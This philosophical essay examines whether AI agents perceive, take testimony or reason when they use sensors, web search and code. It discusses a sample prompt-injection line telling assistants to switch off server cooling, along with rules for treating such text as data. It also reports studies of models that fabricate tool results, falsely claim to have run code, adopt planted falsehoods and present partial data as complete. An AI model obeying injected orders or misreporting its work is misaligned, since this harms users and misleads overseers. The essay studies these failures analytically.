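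A defender of perception can reply that people don't receive raw signals either. The early visual system processes light heavily before a person can think about what she sees, and we still say that she perceives. Her visual system is part of her, and on the textbook definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, the harness is part of the agent too. If the harness sorts the battery charge into three levels, this looks like the agent's own early processing, whereas if the tool does it, the agent receives somebody else's classification. It would be odd if whether the agent perceives the charge depended on which file contains the code. I think this counts more against drawing a sharp boundary around the agent than for or against perception.

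Software can also leave more of the interpretation to the model. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, Penetrative AI (2023), in which a language model interprets sensor signals, supplied as text or digits, to work out things such as what a person is doing. The digits are still text, but no one has interpreted them before the model reads them.

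### Only on request

The thermometer tool returns nothing until the agent calls it. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents a system for running agents over long periods, describes most agents as "perceptually blind" between tool calls. This is partly circular, because the agent has to decide whether to check before it knows whether checking is worthwhile.

Lima and colleagues ran into this problem with the outdoor robot. The model found out about a low battery only if it checked for events between actions. If the charge fell below the threshold just after the robot set off, the robot could keep driving away from its charger until it reached its destination. The instructions specified when to check, but the model sometimes checked irregularly or several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the instructions did not fix this.

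Intermittent sampling alone does not rule out perception, since people also look at things one after another. But a person who is reading will hear a crash in the next room without checking for one, while an agent that depends on calls gets no such unprompted information.

Developers can remove this limitation. In *Springdrift*, the program inserts a block of information into the model's instructions at every cycle, without any tool call. The block mostly describes the agent's own state, including the time, the tasks waiting and a summary of how recent work has gone, but a harness could add a room temperature in the same way. The objection therefore applies to most current designs, not to sensor readings as such. However, *Agentic IoT* notes that the protocols connecting agents to tools were not built for high-frequency sensor data.

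### Reading an instrument or perceiving through it

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether people see through instruments or merely use them to detect things. Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* recounts an exchange about Grover Maxwell's list of cases, which runs from looking through a window to looking through binoculars and then a microscope. Bas van Fraassen replied that the list contains two kinds of case. We can open the window and see a tree directly, and we can walk up to at least some of the things we see through binoculars, but nobody can see a blood platelet with the naked eye.

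Van Fraassen's test gives awkward results for an agent. A technician can walk into the server room and feel the heat, so the temperature is observable to her. The agent has no unaided senses, so nothing would be observable to it, however good its sensors. Van Fraassen was writing about human science, and using his test to settle whether a machine can perceive would beg the question.

Another of his ideas applies better here. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) suggests that we think of instruments as engines that create new phenomena, not as windows onto hidden ones. On this picture, the thermometer tool creates a string of characters, and the agent needs a theory (that the tool works and that it measures this room) to infer the temperature from it. Van Fraassen reports that Paul Teller accepted the picture for voltmeters and spectroscopes but rejected it for microscopes,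 because looking through a microscope is so much like ordinary seeing. A thermometer tool is much more like a voltmeter than a microscope. So even Teller's view, which counts some instruments as windows, gives little support to the claim that an agent perceives a temperature through a number.

In *Seeing the unobservable*, Alspector-Kelly (2004) argues against van Fraassen that technologically enhanced perception extends our experience to things we cannot otherwise see. This argument applies to a person using a microscope, which enhances their eyesight, but a text-only agent has no sense for an instrument to enhance.

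A technician who reads a thermometer on the wall may notice that its glass is cracked, but the agent receives only the reading. Models may infer the room's temperature from the reading so routinely that the step never appears in their reasoning, but the justification for their belief about the temperature still depends on that inference.

Knowledge from instruments does not have to be perceptual. Ernest Sosa (2005), in *Dreams and Skeptics*, sets out conditions for relying on any source, which we can apply to a thermometer. What the source delivers must be safe, roughly meaning that the source would not easily have delivered it falsely. The person must also be so attuned to the source's trustworthiness that she would accept what it delivers, as such, only if it were safe.

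Suppose again that the server-room thermometer has jammed at 31 °C, and that the room happens to be at 31 °C. The agent's belief is true but unsafe, because the tool would have returned the same figure in a cold room. If the thermometer works, the belief is safe, but the agent may still fail the second condition, since it might also have accepted a jammed thermometer's reading. A harness could help by including the last ten readings or a second sensor's figure. Ten identical readings on a day when the weather changed would give the agent a reason to doubt the tool.

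Sosa went on to argue that instruments and testimony justify beliefs in a similar way, through their reliability. If that is right, it makes little difference to the agent's justification whether we say that the thermometer "tells" it the temperature. One objection is that we can blame a colleague who gives her word about the temperature carelessly, but it makes no sense to blame a thermometer. Perhaps her word justifies our belief partly because she is answerable for it, and a thermometer can't provide that kind of justification. This seems a good reason to treat a bare reading as instrumental knowledge, a category separate from perception and testimony.

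### A number and a picture

A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can read the dial itself. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model for this and other robot tasks. Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, walks around an industrial site and photographs thermometers, pressure gauges and other instruments, and the model works out each value from the needle, the tick marks and the printed unit. In Google DeepMind's tests, the previous version succeeded 23% of the time and the new one 86%, or 93% when it also zoomed in and ran code.

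A tool that returns the number directly would avoid these reading errors. But a photograph can also show that the glass has cracked or that the needle is stuck against its stop, which gives the agent some of the technician's reasons for doubt.

The objection from format is also weaker for a photograph, because an image varies by degrees with the scene and nobody has put it into words before the model receives it. In the greenhouse, somebody had chosen to measure soil moisture and had installed probes for it, but there was no sensor for wilting, so Claude had to recognise from the picture that the leaves were not wilting. Similarly, the model in the robot system from Lima and colleagues receives the word "success", whereas Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 can judge from several camera views whether a blue pen is in its holder. The content is much the same, but in the second case the agent does the recognising.

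Still, an image in the context doesn't guarantee an image-like representation inside the model. Some models encode pictures and words into the same kind of token, and we can't tell from the pixels alone whether a model retains fine differences of angle and shade or quickly reduces the picture to something like a caption.

A camera doesn't automatically provide continuous perception either. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed three kinds of gauge while a machine moved them at controlled speeds, and gave the videos to two OpenAI and two Google models at five frames a second. To pass, a model needed an average error of at most 5% on a normalised scale and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only in two settings of one gauge. The models often gave one value for several frames and then jumped to another, although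 the pointer had moved in every frame. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models were using a few snapshots and repeating the last value in between. Newer models may do better, but this pattern looks more like consulting a series of photographs than watching a needle move.

The experiment also shows that a model can receive information without having access to it in Block's 1995 sense. Each video included a digital clock, which the models could read almost perfectly. The needle was in the same frames, but its movement often had no effect on the readings they gave.

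Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Butter-Bench*, which tested a robot that language models steered around an office. The system supplied pictures at the start and end of each movement and every second in between. The best model of that time completed 40% of the tasks, while people who operated the same robot with the same tools averaged 95%. In one task, the person the robot was looking for had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. Every model failed this task every time, while every person succeeded. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the models' failures to missed social cues. The scores alone don't show whether the models failed to recognise that nobody was there or recognised it and didn't act on it. The agent could have had access to the person's absence only in the second case.

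This uncertainty is smaller for a number, because a number contains so little that the model could miss. A photograph can stay in the context for some time before a question about the cracked glass leads the model to use that part of it. In this respect, an image is more like what people saw in Lamme's experiments than a number is.

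## A web search result

Suppose the server room has reached 31 °C and the agent needs to know whether the servers can run safely at that temperature. Engineers at the manufacturer tested the server model, settled on a maximum safe temperature and wrote it down. No sensor measures that limit, so the agent has to find what they wrote.

### From the query to the text

The model writes a query, perhaps the name of the server followed by "maximum operating temperature". A search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them, and the tool returns the first few. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a service that returns up to five results per call, each with a title, a web address and some text. Many agents can then make another call to insert the text of one of the pages into the context. With other search tools, a second model reads the pages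 and writes an answer, and the agent receives only that answer.

Suppose the manufacturer's page contains the lines "Up to 35 °C in continuous use" and "Up to 45 °C for no more than one hour". The engineer who wrote them is responsible for both. The search engine's ranking is not a claim about temperature, and gives the agent at most a reason to think the page relevant. The snippet, a short extract that appears under the title, consists of the engineer's words, but software chose where to cut them. If the extract stops after "Up to 45 °C", the agent reads the limit without the one-hour condition, which the engineer would never have left out. If a second model condenses the page to "The server tolerates temperatures up to 45 °C", the agent reads a misleading sentence that no person wrote.

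An agent can correct this by opening the page, but agents don't always do so. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a wrong hint raised the share of answers naming the hinted candidate from 2% to 10% for the model Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted the hint, the search had found the page with the right answer, but the agent opened it in only three. The search had not found the page in any of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the hint. These numbers are small, and the agents could also have found the evidence in snippets or other pages.

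Each step can also remove information the agent needs to judge the claim, such as the author's name or the date. An agent that receives only the summary can use "45 °C" as a premise, but it can't tell whether the figure came from an engineer or a customer on a forum.

### Testimony with and without a speaker

The opened page is clearly testimony. The agent gets the limit of 35 °C because somebody vouched for it, and its belief depends on that person's knowledge and honesty. If a competitor put up a page with a false limit, the agent would believe a lie. The page is testimony even though the engineer never had this agent in mind. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, which readers learn from although she did not write them for publication.

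The ranking and the summary are harder to classify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify: a testifier must intend to convey the information, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible source, and be something one can trust, not merely rely on. On the usual view, a summarising model meets none of these conditions. Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine is speaking keeps her grounds for believing the announcement. The ranking is not even a candidate for testimony, because it contains no statement about servers that could be true or false.

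Freiman has tried several names for what machines give us instead. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, used "quasi-testimony", which allows that devices can testify under some conditions without treating them as people. Then Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejected both "testimony-based" and "instrument-based" as descriptions of what people learn from such systems. His 2024 concept, AI-testimony, has three main conditions:

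1. The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
3. The hearer experiences it much as she would experience a person's testimony.

The second condition separates the page from the summary. When Freiman's phone reads out a text message from his brother, the testimony is his brother's, however complicated the electronics. By the same reasoning, the opened page is the engineer's testimony and the summary is AI-testimony. The third condition doesn't carry over to the agent, because Freiman's definition assumes a human hearer and the agent may have no experiences at all. Replacing it with a condition about format would exclude almost nothing, since a summary and a page both reach the model as text.

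Pages that models wrote and people published are another problem. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor realizes this but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student selected the essay, Freiman's second condition may exclude it, although it seems to be just the sort of case the concept is for. Many web pages have a similar history. If a company publishes a model's draft under its own name, the company is answerable for the contents even if nobody there wrote any of it, which seems enough to treat the page as the company's testimony.

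Bell thinks that revising the concept of testimony does little to settle the questions that matter. Suppose two summarising models give the agent different temperature limits for the same server, 35 °C and 45 °C. Calling both outputs AI-testimony doesn't help the agent choose between them. Bell proposes that we reason about a machine as if it were a human testifier, unless it differs from one in a way that bears on the question. Philosophers already advise a layperson faced with two rival experts to look at their track records, their interests and whether other experts agree, and we can ask the same about the two models. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and argues that the intermediate category of quasi-testimony is unnecessary.

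Bell's proposal works well for deciding which source to rely on but less well for assigning blame, since a model that drops the words "for no more than one hour" has not broken a promise. Freiman would look for responsibility among the people and institutions behind the model, though he admits that it's difficult to divide it among so many. But the agent doesn't need to settle this before it uses the search result. It relies on the engineer's word for the limit, and it relies on the search tool, much as it relies on a thermometer, to show what the engineer wrote. The engineer may be wrong even if the tool copied the page perfectly, and the tool may cut short a page that was correct.

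Freiman and Bell write about machines as speakers and people as hearers. During a web search the hearer is a machine too, and experiments can test whether it treats a page the way a person treats another person's testimony.

### When the page contradicts what the model learned

In most of these experiments, researchers record a model's unaided answer, show it a text that supports a different answer, and ask again. The early results seemed to conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes studies in which models often ignored a text that contradicted their training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers forged the texts. A 2021 study swapped one name in an otherwise unchanged passage, and models kept their trained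 answer about 47% of the time, presumably because the rest of the passage still fitted the true answer and revealed the change. When a later study used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed them about 96% of the time.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions and tested six models. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models were less likely to follow a document the further its figure was from the truth. For a drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, for example, GPT-4o accepted a document that gave 45 mg but not one that gave 300 mg. Models were also less likely to follow a document the more confident they had been in their own answer. Later work has mostly confirmed both patterns.

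Yang and colleagues tested 14 more recent models that could search for themselves. For each of 418 factual questions, they chose a false answer in advance, and another model rewrote the search results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. The agents gave plausible false answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, as their final answer 68.0% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd figures or dates 36.9% of the time, and answers to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) took a smaller version of the test and adopted about half of the plausible false answers.

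Some of this is reasonable, because a model's training stops at a certain date and it should rely on a current page over its own memory about who holds an office. Adoption was highest for facts that change quickly. But the 14 models also adopted 56.4% of the plausible false answers on questions they had answered correctly without searching, and the rate was above half even for facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

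A model that simply follows tools will do well whenever the tool is right, so *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) included wrong tool results as well as correct ones. It tested four small instruction-tuned models on 542 questions and checked whether each model was right on its own. The models followed a correct tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases where they had been wrong. When they had been right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases. These models show little sign of checking the tool's answer against their own knowledge, but they are much weaker than current leading models.

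The effect of confidence depends on how the conflict arises. In a single-author preprint, Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%, almost regardless of how famous the subject was. When the models answered first and were then told that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85% and 84%, and fame mattered a great deal. Claude followed the source on 95% of the obscure subjects but 72% of the famous ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it almost every time.

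Before the model answers, its knowledge of the director is only in its weights, while the false sentence is in the context. Once it has written its answer, both are in the context. One explanation is that a model's knowledge from training has less influence than text in its context until the model has put that knowledge into words. Another is that models tend not to contradict what they have already written.

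Plausibility matters even when a model has been told to ignore the text. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and showed it a passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its beliefs, 33.7% when the passage contradicted them plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched. If the model believed that an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, for example, a passage attributing them to the planet's gravity would be plausible, and one attributing them to a dance party would be far-fetched. Jeripity Venkata gave a similar instruction and found much less influence from the text, with GPT-5.5 following a false sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%. But he also warned the models that the document might contain errors, and he used a single sentence, whereas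 Sun and colleagues used whole passages and questions with more than one defensible answer.

Errors of this kind can also survive a long investigation. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 research tasks to agents that plan, search repeatedly and write a report. Without interference, no report reached the false conclusion that Zhu and colleagues had prepared for its task. After they added one misleading document to the pages the agents could find, an average of 54.7% of reports reached it. Five models with search tools had already checked every such document and classified it as misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents that were misled.

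### Weighing a witness or believing one's eyes

Models resist implausible claims on a page and hold on more firmly to what they know well, but this doesn't show whether they treat the page as testimony or as perception, because people do the same with their own eyes. Someone who sees an elephant in the office corridor will look again before believing it, and the better she knows the building, the longer she will look. A better test is whether the agent considers who is speaking and whether independent sources agree, because these questions arise for witnesses and hardly make sense for eyesight.

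The stated source of a search result seems to have little effect on whether models adopt its content. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six models to take the labels into account. Adoption of the false content stayed between 71.1% and 72.4% across the labels, compared with 75.4% without labels. It was 70.3% when a result's reliability was marked "low" and 74.9% when it was marked "high". It also made little difference whether the false content arrived through the search tool or as information from the user. Zhu and colleagues did find that adoption varied with a document's style and the authority of the institution behind it, so some signs of a good source do affect models. However, adding more misleading documents after the first didn't consistently increase adoption, whereas a person usually believes three apparently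 independent witnesses more readily than one.

The evidence on ranking is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same adoption whether the misleading documents appeared at the front of the results (66.2%), at the back (64.5%) or throughout (65.5%). But *The Synthetic Web* (2026) found that a false article ranked first was enough to mislead GPT-4o. In a typical run, GPT-4o searched once, read the article and gave the false figure with 90% confidence, although one more search would have found three true articles. These results are compatible if ranking mainly affects what an agent reads before it stops, since the agents in the first study went on searching. However, GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure, so stopping too soon is only part of the explanation.

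Models can weigh evidence when all of it is in their context. In *DRNOISE* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered all 100 questions correctly from a full set of original records, and 91 when the context also contained a false summary. It mostly relied on the records rather than the summary.

What agents tell the user fits neither testimony nor perception well. A person who repeats a claim she doubts will normally add "according to the website", and a person who knows that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal will say so. Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on false content from the search tool or the code tool. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning about adopted search results, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. The model could reason about the doubt and presumably could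 have reported it, but the doubt had no effect on the answer.

Perhaps these agents adopt a result because they interpret their task as requiring it, as a clerk copies a figure from a file, and not because they take it to be true. This would explain why Claude and GPT-5.5 drop a false document when told to use their own knowledge, and why the models in the study by Zhu and colleagues rejected documents as fact-checkers but relied on them as researchers. It doesn't explain why adoption only fell from 75.4% to 67.6% when Yang and colleagues told six models to compare the results with what they already knew.

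Relying on a web page is justified in the way that relying on testimony is, but agents often behave as if they had seen the fact for themselves. They start from the premise that the limit is 45 °C when they know only that somebody wrote it. Even a theory of testimony that allows trust by default wouldn't excuse the agents that did this just after writing down a reason for doubt.

### Orders on a web page

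People also use language to give orders. The scenes we perceive normally contain none, apart from things like road signs and gestures, which other people make to direct us. A forum page about the server could easily contain the line "AI assistants reading this must switch off the cooling". Engineers call this prompt injection. The line reaches the model as text, like the user's instructions, so a model that ignored where text came from might obey it.

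The gpt-oss format ranks tools last, but OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, goes further and gives tool outputs no authority by default. Models should treat instructions in tool outputs, quoted text and attached files as information, unless someone with authority delegates it, for example a user who asks the agent to follow the steps on a certain page. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool outputs. In its example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what to do for the user.

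Under both rules, the model replaces "switch off the cooling" with "this page contains an instruction to switch off the cooling". A cautious hearer of testimony starts from the same kind of premise. If she hears an assertion, she can then ask whether it is true. An order isn't true or false, and an unknown forum author has no standing to give one, so the agent has nothing further to do unless the user's request calls for it.

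Many ordinary instructions are implicit assertions. "Stop the fan before cleaning the filter" on the manufacturer's page means roughly that cleaning the filter with the fan running is dangerous or causes damage. If the user has asked the agent to guide a technician through the cleaning, the agent should pass this on because the user wants the job done safely and the agent trusts the manufacturer's knowledge, not because the manufacturer has any right to command it.

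For assertions, the constitution leaves more to judgment. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This requires the sensitivity to sources that was weak in the experiment with Reuters and Reddit labels. That weakness matters for security as well as accuracy, because someone who can't give an agent orders can still lie to it. The misleading documents that Zhu and colleagues planted contained no instructions to the agent. A forum post claiming that this server's cooling unit must be off whenever the room is above 30 °C might have the same effect as the order, and a rule about instructions wouldn't cover it.

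## The output of code the agent has run

A web page contains other people's claims, but when an agent runs code it wrote itself, there may be no such claim to rely on. Suppose the server-room thermometer adds a reading to a log every ten minutes, and somebody asks for last week's average. The agent writes a short script that opens the log and averages the week's 1,008 readings. The harness runs the script and inserts its output, "24.6", into the context.

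The agent chose every step of the calculation but didn't work out the number, and the readings never entered its context. The result could therefore be a conclusion of the agent's reasoning, an observation of what happened when the script ran, or testimony the agent accepts from a machine.

### Reasoning done outside the model

If the model had added up the readings in its written reasoning, that would clearly count as reasoning. Having an interpreter, the program that runs the code, do the same sum seems a small change, much like a person doing it with pencil and paper.

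Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together. Players solved some problems faster and more reliably by moving or turning a piece on the screen than by working everything out in their heads. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions because their purpose is to make thinking easier, while a pragmatic action brings the player physically closer to the goal. Running the script is an epistemic action, since it leaves the server room as it was and spares the model from reading 1,008 numbers and making mistakes in adding them. Starting the spare air conditioner is a pragmatic action. One call can be both, because a script might average the old entries and then delete them to save space.

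But an epistemic action doesn't by itself make the result part of the agent's thinking. The Tetris player still has to look at the piece after turning it, and an agent can finish a calculation outside itself without using the answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) examined agents that answered 158 multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the tool result. In the other, the agents received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. They computed the right value about as often in both conditions, but gave it as their answer less often when they had the table of contents. Somebody who reaches a conclusion by reasoning already has that conclusion, but these agents could compute the right value and still give a different answer.

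Philosophers have argued about a related case since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer's part of the proof was too long for anyone to check by hand, and some philosophers concluded that we know the theorem only from observing what a computer did. Burge disagreed. Duede and Davey write in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that he argued Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on observation, insofar as their program simply automated human forms of mathematical reasoning. Duede and Davey agree with him.

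The agent's script also automates a familiar piece of reasoning, so on Burge's view the agent may be as entitled to the arithmetic as if it had done the sum itself. But this entitlement covers only the numbers in the log. Suppose the logging program writes −999 whenever the sensor is offline, which happened twice last week. Someone adding up the readings by hand would notice the first −999, but the script includes it. The two entries lower the average from 26.6 °C to 24.6 °C, so the agent has a false belief about the room even though its arithmetic is correct.

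### An experiment or a machine's word

Developers often run a program to see whether it crashes, and agents do the same. This is much like doing an experiment. If one line of the log has a comma in place of a decimal point, the script may stop with an error that the agent could not have foreseen from its plan. In this sense, "the script printed 24.6" is an observation. "The average of the log is 24.6" is the conclusion of a calculation, and the agent can infer it from the observation only by assuming that the script is correct. An agent looking for a bug cares about the observation, while the person who asked about last week cares only about the conclusion.

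The testimony reading is less plausible. An interpreter makes no claims about server rooms, and the script and the log determine what it prints. If the average is misleading because the agent forgot about the −999 entries, the agent is at fault. The agent needs the interpreter to be reliable only in the way a thermometer is.

Testimony becomes a better comparison when the agent can't follow what the program does. Duede and Davey argue that it is difficult to get a priori mathematical knowledge from the outputs of language models and other deep neural networks, as Appel and Haken did from their program, because these networks are so opaque. An agent can reread every line of its own script, but some of the tools it calls are neural networks, whose calculations it can't follow. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) describes agents that could call a graph neural network, which classifies items partly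 by the links between them. The agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and those built on stronger language models did so more completely, even though their own abilities gave them better alternatives. These agents were in much the same position as Barnett's police chief, who has the detective's conclusion but not the clues.

A mixed description seems most accurate for a script that the agent wrote. The agent designed the calculation by reasoning and learned the answer by observing the output.

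### Which tokens count as the model's own

Developers face a version of the same question when they train models to use tools, because they must decide which parts of a run count as the model's doing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a rule scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. The record of an attempt is one long text containing the model's reasoning and calls along with the results the harness inserted. If training treated every token as a choice, it would reward the model for "choosing" the words of a Wikipedia article that a search engine had returned.

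Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and left the inserted tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Engineers call this loss masking. In simplified form,

$$L = \frac{\sum_t I(y_t)\,\ell_t}{\sum_t I(y_t)}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\ell_t$ is its contribution to the loss. $I(y_t)$ is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. The inserted passages still matter, because the model's choice of each later token depends on everything before it. Training therefore affects what the model does after reading a passage, but doesn't teach it to write the passage.

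Jin and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the mask and tested both versions on seven sets of questions. The masked version did better on all seven. On average, 43.1% of its answers exactly matched the correct one, compared with 34.3% without the mask. *ZeroSearch* (2025) repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a simulated search engine. The averages were much closer, at 36.07% with the mask and 34.53% without it, and the scores were identical on two of the seven sets. The size of the benefit seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

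Developers usually justify the mask on the grounds that the model didn't write the masked text. *R1-Searcher* (2025) treats retrieved documents as observations from the environment and notes that "the model is not intended to generate these documents". *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) adds that without the mask, training would encourage a model to generate external content instead of learning when and how to search. But authorship can't be the only reason masking helps, because in *SSRL* (2025) it improved performance even though the model had no search engine and wrote the "retrieved" information itself. Part of the benefit may come from leaving out long passages that add noise.

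*R-Search* (2025) uses a slightly different mask. It excludes the retrieved documents from the loss but includes the evidence the model writes based on them, so the model is answerable for how it interprets a source but not for the source's content.

These experiments concern retrieved passages, but the same rule would apply to the office agent's script. Training would count the script as the model's own and leave out its output, "24.6". If the model had done the sum in its written reasoning, the number would have counted too. The rule is consistent with the mixed description above, but it is only a training method and doesn't settle what justifies the agent in believing the number.

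### Results that no tool returned

A language model can also write a program's output itself. Its training data includes many transcripts in which output follows code, so after writing a script, the model can easily continue with a plausible output. Harnesses prevent this by stopping generation at the tool call.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models in a harness that lacked such a stop. Depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run in between 0% and 42.5% of runs. In 469 runs of the proprietary models, the agent made no working call. In 462 of these, the model wrote the call and the final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the call could run. The harness's design clearly mattered, since Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% when it used its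 native format for calls. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

Readers can easily miss invented results. Three people judged a sample of Gurram's runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task. They accepted as correct eight answers in which the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

Stopping at the call can't help when the model has no tool to call. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which it had tested without a code tool. The model often claimed to have run Python code anyway and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce suggested several explanations, including that such models lose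 their earlier reasoning between turns. When a user asks where a number came from, the model may then have nothing to consult and may make up a plausible answer. In OpenAI's own tests on questions about people, o3 made more accurate claims and more inaccurate claims than the earlier o1.

All of this only partly resembles human hallucination, though engineers use that word for it. On Beck's account, a hallucination comes from a capacity that needs present stimulation to succeed. An invented "24.1" comes from the model's ability to continue text, which can succeed without any tool. The o3 case is more like confabulation, in which people with certain memory disorders sincerely give false accounts of what they have done.

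The effects can still be much like those of a hallucination. Once the model has written "24.1" into its context, the invented number can meet Block's conditions for access as fully as a real one would. It differs from a real one in its cause, which would show up in the harness's record of calls.

Models also invent results after a genuine call if the tool returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for information such as a bank balance, made it call the right tool and returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or declined for an invented reason, such as a policy. Sometimes it made up a balance, and sometimes it presented the garbled string it had received as the balance.

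The model's honesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. When the result carried an error status, the model was honest every time. When the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues reported this breakdown only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used a related model to judge the answers, and checked only a small sample by hand. The model behaved as if it had accepted the tool's report that the call had worked, without comparing the status with the value. Requiring the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed cut the rate of dishonest answers to 0.87%.

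### Wrong results that look right

An agent that relies on a real but wrong result is more like a person having an illusion, who misperceives something that is there, than a person hallucinating, who sees something that isn't. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models the output of a broken calculator, with a digit changed, the magnitude wrong or the sign reversed. The models tended to copy the wrong answer, often with an invented justification, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator. A warning that the tool could make mistakes helped most models, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

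Newer models still make the same mistake. In part of the experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues asked 14 models to solve 300 arithmetic problems by running code, and multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to two. In half of the problems, they also reversed the signs. The models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved without the tool. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, which could solve 93.6% of the problems unaided. Models noticed reversed signs more often than other errors. They also made more calls when the output was wrong, which suggests that they sometimes suspected a fault.

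The models adopted wrong numbers much more often when the code tool returned them than when the user supplied the same output. With search results, the difference was small. So the models seem to give weight to the source for code output, and they would usually be right to, because a working interpreter almost never gets arithmetic wrong. The experiment therefore tested a fault that agents will rarely meet. Wrong output is more likely to come from the script or the data.

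Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested more realistic faults, such as locked databases, files the agent had no permission to read, and reads that returned only part of the data. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent, and stated wrong or unsupported answers as fact 6% to 26% of the time. In one run, a read returned only half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added these up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750.

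Agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of the runs with partial data, but in only 15.3% of the runs where the system refused permission. When the data came back damaged or incomplete, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so most seem to have accepted the data as first returned. Kaynar and colleagues call all these answers fabricated, but the label doesn't fit the $32,000 total well, because that agent invented nothing and correctly added the rows it had.

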